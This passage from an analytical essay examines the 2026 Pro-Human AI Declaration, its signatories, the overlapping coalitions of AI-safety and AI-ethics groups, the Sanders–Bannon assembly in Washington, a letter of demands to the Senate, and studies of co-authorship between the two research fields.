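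Malo Bourgon of MIRI is a more surprising signatory. In the preamble, the drafters deplore an "influential fringe" that "even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, hopes that people will enhance their own minds before they try to solve alignment, which would alter humanity. Bourgon may think the preamble objects only to changes forced on people, but Torres could fairly ask him whether he reads it that way.

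Supporters also describe the text's purpose in very different ways. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies is quoted accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Torres might make the same accusation, apart from the mention of families. The campaign group Ekō, which is collecting public signatures for the text, presents it as a fight against billionaires such as Musk and Altman, who it says are making "the rich even more filthy rich". Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, also mentions surveillance, energy bills and health-care costs.

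Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, signed with reservations. It wrote that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies would need more work before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed, but the AFL-CIO, a separate organisation and the main federation of American unions, did not. The Verge first reported, based on information from FLI, that the federation had signed, but later corrected the article. Without the federation's signature, FLI has a weaker basis for telling a senator that organised labour supports the whole text.

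### Mustafa Suleyman and the exclusion of industry

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, so FLI would not have let him into the meeting in New Orleans. He was not on the list of signatories in April but had joined it by December. FLI's rule excluded companies only from the drafting, so he was free to sign afterwards, when he could no longer weaken the text. Engineers at Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed in their own names.

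It is less clear what Suleyman has agreed to. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that he had not signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Two months later, he called for a "humanist" AI with limits that keep it under human control (Shehadi, 2025, *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*). But Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* describes his goal as "humanist superintelligence", and his job is to make Microsoft's systems powerful enough to compete with the best.

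Accepting the Declaration's principle on superintelligence would require Microsoft to wait for a scientific consensus, but he could sign and carry on if he thinks a humanist superintelligence is safe by definition. The executives who signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023 were also free to carry on, and critics have held that against them since. FLI could find out what he means by asking him to say publicly what Microsoft would have to stop doing.

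### Meredith Whittaker and the critics who did not sign

Meredith Whittaker is the best evidence that someone from the ethics camp can change sides on a shared text without changing her views. According to AI Now Institute, she is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and co-founded AI Now, where she is still chief adviser. In a 2023 news report that AI Now Institute reposted, she mocked the extinction statement as technology leaders overpromising their product. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* describes an interview with Slate in which she repeatedly contrasted the harm that marginalised people already suffer with the harm that might one day reach the very powerful.

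She was among the first signatories of the Declaration in March 2026, but does not seem to have explained publicly why she signed. Her earlier objections suggest a reason. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of them. No executive of a leading AI company was among the Declaration's prominent first supporters, and it would make companies liable for harm and limit corporate power, the subject of most of her work. She could support those measures while remaining sceptical about superintelligence. Suleyman's later signature slightly weakens this explanation.

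The other critics did not follow her. On 19 April the list of signatories did not include DAIR, AI Now, Gebru, Bender, Hanna or Torres. Their absence is unsurprising. A few weeks later, Hanna and Bender were ridiculing Sanders for discussing existential risk with Tegmark, who had organised the meeting in New Orleans. The text's mention of superintelligence, FLI's role in writing and promoting it, and Bannon's signature could each have been enough to keep them from signing.

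### Two organisations with overlapping members

The ethics critics had already formed a large coalition of their own. In July 2025, more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose President Trump's plan for AI, which they said the industry had written. The AI Now Institute lists DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League among the members, along with nurses, environmentalists, disability-rights lawyers and the service workers' union SEIU. The coalition wants affected communities to decide where institutions use AI and to be able to reject some technologies altogether. Its launch statement did not mention superintelligence.

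AI Now co-director Sarah Myers West said in a podcast interview posted by the institute that AI Now helped to convene the group, which soon passed 100 organisations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) puts the number at more than 130. FLI, the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode were not members at the launch. The plan covered work, schools, policing, immigration and energy. A safety group could have supported most of it, but the plan contained little about such a group's main worry.

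FLI helped found a different body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Aguirre is one of five co-founders, along with Frank McCourt, the businessman who started Project Liberty. According to Pro-Human AI Coalition, the steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition coordinates policy work, tests campaign messages, and works with countries other than the United States and China. It also wants to build its own "safe, open, and fair" AI systems.

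This is a real joint organisation, with a chief executive and a division of work. It links halt advocates with philanthropists and data rights campaigners, and its members include the Center for AI and Digital Policy. But it is hard to call it an organisation of both camps, because the best-known ethics institutes helped to build another one.

The two sides do share some allies. At least ten groups belong to the People's AI Action Plan and have also signed FLI's Declaration:

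- *Labour and workers:* the American Federation of Teachers and TechEquity
- *Consumers and the economy:* Public Citizen and the Economic Security Project
- *Campaigning and technology policy:* Ekō, the Demand Progress Education Fund, the Tech Oversight Project and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy
- *Law and investment:* the Tech Justice Law Project and Open MIC, which puts pressure on companies through their shareholders

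These groups evidently see no contradiction in working with both camps. A teachers' union can talk to AI Now about software that monitors teachers and to FLI about chatbots that act as companions to pupils. If the camps ever negotiate a joint programme, Public Citizen will probably have to bring them together.

### Sanders, Bannon and the nationalist right

On 15 September 2026 FLI held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to press Congress to act on AI. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The programme in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) included Randi Weingarten, Megan Garcia, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, actors, and Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws, and Greg Casar, the Democrat behind the bill to ban superintelligence, were both due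 to speak.

Sanders and Bannon headlined the summit. Both attacked the power of the technology companies, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off the party's supply of chips (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also preferred an executive order to a law, because he thought Congress would take too long. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, endorsed a pause on advanced AI.

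The disagreement about China is serious for halt advocates because a lasting halt needs Chinese agreement. A treaty like MIRI's would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and Bannon's supporters would be among the first to object. They may be useful allies in passing a law on American companies but then oppose the treaty meant to follow it.

Ethics critics have a more basic objection to the alliance. Members of the People's AI Action Plan complain that governments already use AI to violate people's rights in immigration and policing. Bannon supports the administration that does much of this, and he has long campaigned for stricter treatment of immigrants. Sharing a stage with him makes him more respectable to Sanders's supporters. An alliance with him also means asking immigrants to put their own safety aside for its sake. The administration has also attacked Colorado's law against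 algorithmic discrimination, so the critics would be helping a movement whose leaders oppose some of the rules the critics most want.

The history of Humans First suggests a further danger, that left-wing volunteers in a cross-party group can end up working for somebody else's cause. In March 2026 the group brought dozens of New Yorkers of different politics together in a church hall. Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the left-wing climate group Sunrise, was one of its organisers, and Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, represented it on the right. In late April, exactly a month later, it became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy", under the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Spitfire News reports that the group's social-media accounts were full of its MAGA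 members even while its organisers were telling people in Manhattan that it was nonpartisan.

Defenders of the alliance reply that the danger is more urgent than their other quarrels. Javorsky kept hearing in New Orleans that people would not be able to debate anything else if they got AI wrong. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. Weingarten made the more practical argument to Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that they would become nervous if it acted with other unions, churches and "some allies on the other side of the aisle".

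Weingarten's argument seems right about legislation, because a federal law needs Republican votes. Javorsky's argument will persuade only people who already expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing story has no reason to overlook deportations to prevent it.

But the reply does not show that ethics groups have to appear beside Bannon. AI Now and many Republican governors opposed the moratorium in 2025 without founding a joint group. Separate campaigns for the same vote would give Weingarten most of the pressure she wants, and no group would have to vouch for another. They would be less useful for a treaty or a new regulator, because somebody has to negotiate the details.

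### What the groups asked Congress for

The day after the assembly, a group of organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate with three demands for any federal AI law, in a letter that ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine the models, including those that companies use only internally.
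- States should keep the right to pass stricter laws.

FLI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the safety-research group FAR.AI signed the nearest thing to a common legislative programme, together with Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories also agreed that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports is best known for product testing, so its signature shows how far this warning had spread since 2023.

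The letter's third demand, that Congress not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, addresses the bargain that federal preemption offers safety groups. It would protect Colorado's law without mentioning it, which is some evidence that the safety groups would stand by their allies. Turning down an actual bill, especially one with strong federal standards, would be better evidence. Signing a letter is easy, and the signatories also wanted to keep the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

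The programme is otherwise mostly about frontier AI. The signatories mentioned whistleblowers and children's chatbots as further matters for Congress, but did not ask for a halt or for rules on hiring software, policing or data centres. AI Now and DAIR do not appear to have signed, nor do PauseAI, ControlAI or MIRI. The letter therefore united the moderate safety groups with consumer advocates, but apparently without the people in both camps who most want companies to stop building AGI.

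Some groups then tried to make their demands cost politicians something. FLI is a charity that cannot support candidates, so others had to do it. In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter from progressive groups demanding that they commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition", according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. On the same day, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts who had the AI industry's backing, as Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported. (A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

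A threat of this kind works only if politicians believe that voters will carry it out. They had reason to doubt it, because Alex Bores, who centred his New York congressional campaign on AI safety, lost his primary in June. Guardrails Action's letter came from progressive groups, which also shows how hard it is to take the left-right alliance into an election, because Weingarten and Bannon could sign the same principles in March but will almost never want the same candidate to win.

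### Whether the researchers recognise each other

Researchers in the two fields still seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller looked at pairs of authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1 percent of the pairs were in the same field. If authors chose partners at random, the share would be 50 percent if the two fields were equally large and 58 percent if one field had 70 percent of the authors, both well below the share they found.

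Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two researchers along a chain of co-authors. Researchers in different fields were further apart than those in the same field, and more often had no chain between them. Most chains ran through a handful of authors and papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed even a few of these brokers from the data, the separation between the fields rose sharply.

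That last result partly follows from the method, since removing the people who connect two groups necessarily leaves them less connected. The useful finding is that most of the remaining contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected researchers and could disappear if they retired or changed subject. The study dates from December 2025, so it cannot show whether the Declaration changed anything, and two researchers who sign the same text in March are unlikely to have published a paper together by December.

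The safety side has shown more recognition. By signing the Declaration, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn endorsed honest claims about AI, liability for harm and limits on corporate influence, all of which ethics critics had demanded first. This fits Häggström's observation that safety researchers rarely minded the ethicists' work. But they have not conceded that their own warnings help the companies, which is the concession Bender and Gebru would most want.

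Public campaigns also depend on brokers. The American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen connect FLI's coalition to AI Now's, much as a few authors connect the two research fields. Their members could end that connection if, for instance, a local branch of the teachers' union objected to Bannon's name on the list. FLI would still have hundreds of signatures, but many fewer people who could get a response from AI Now.
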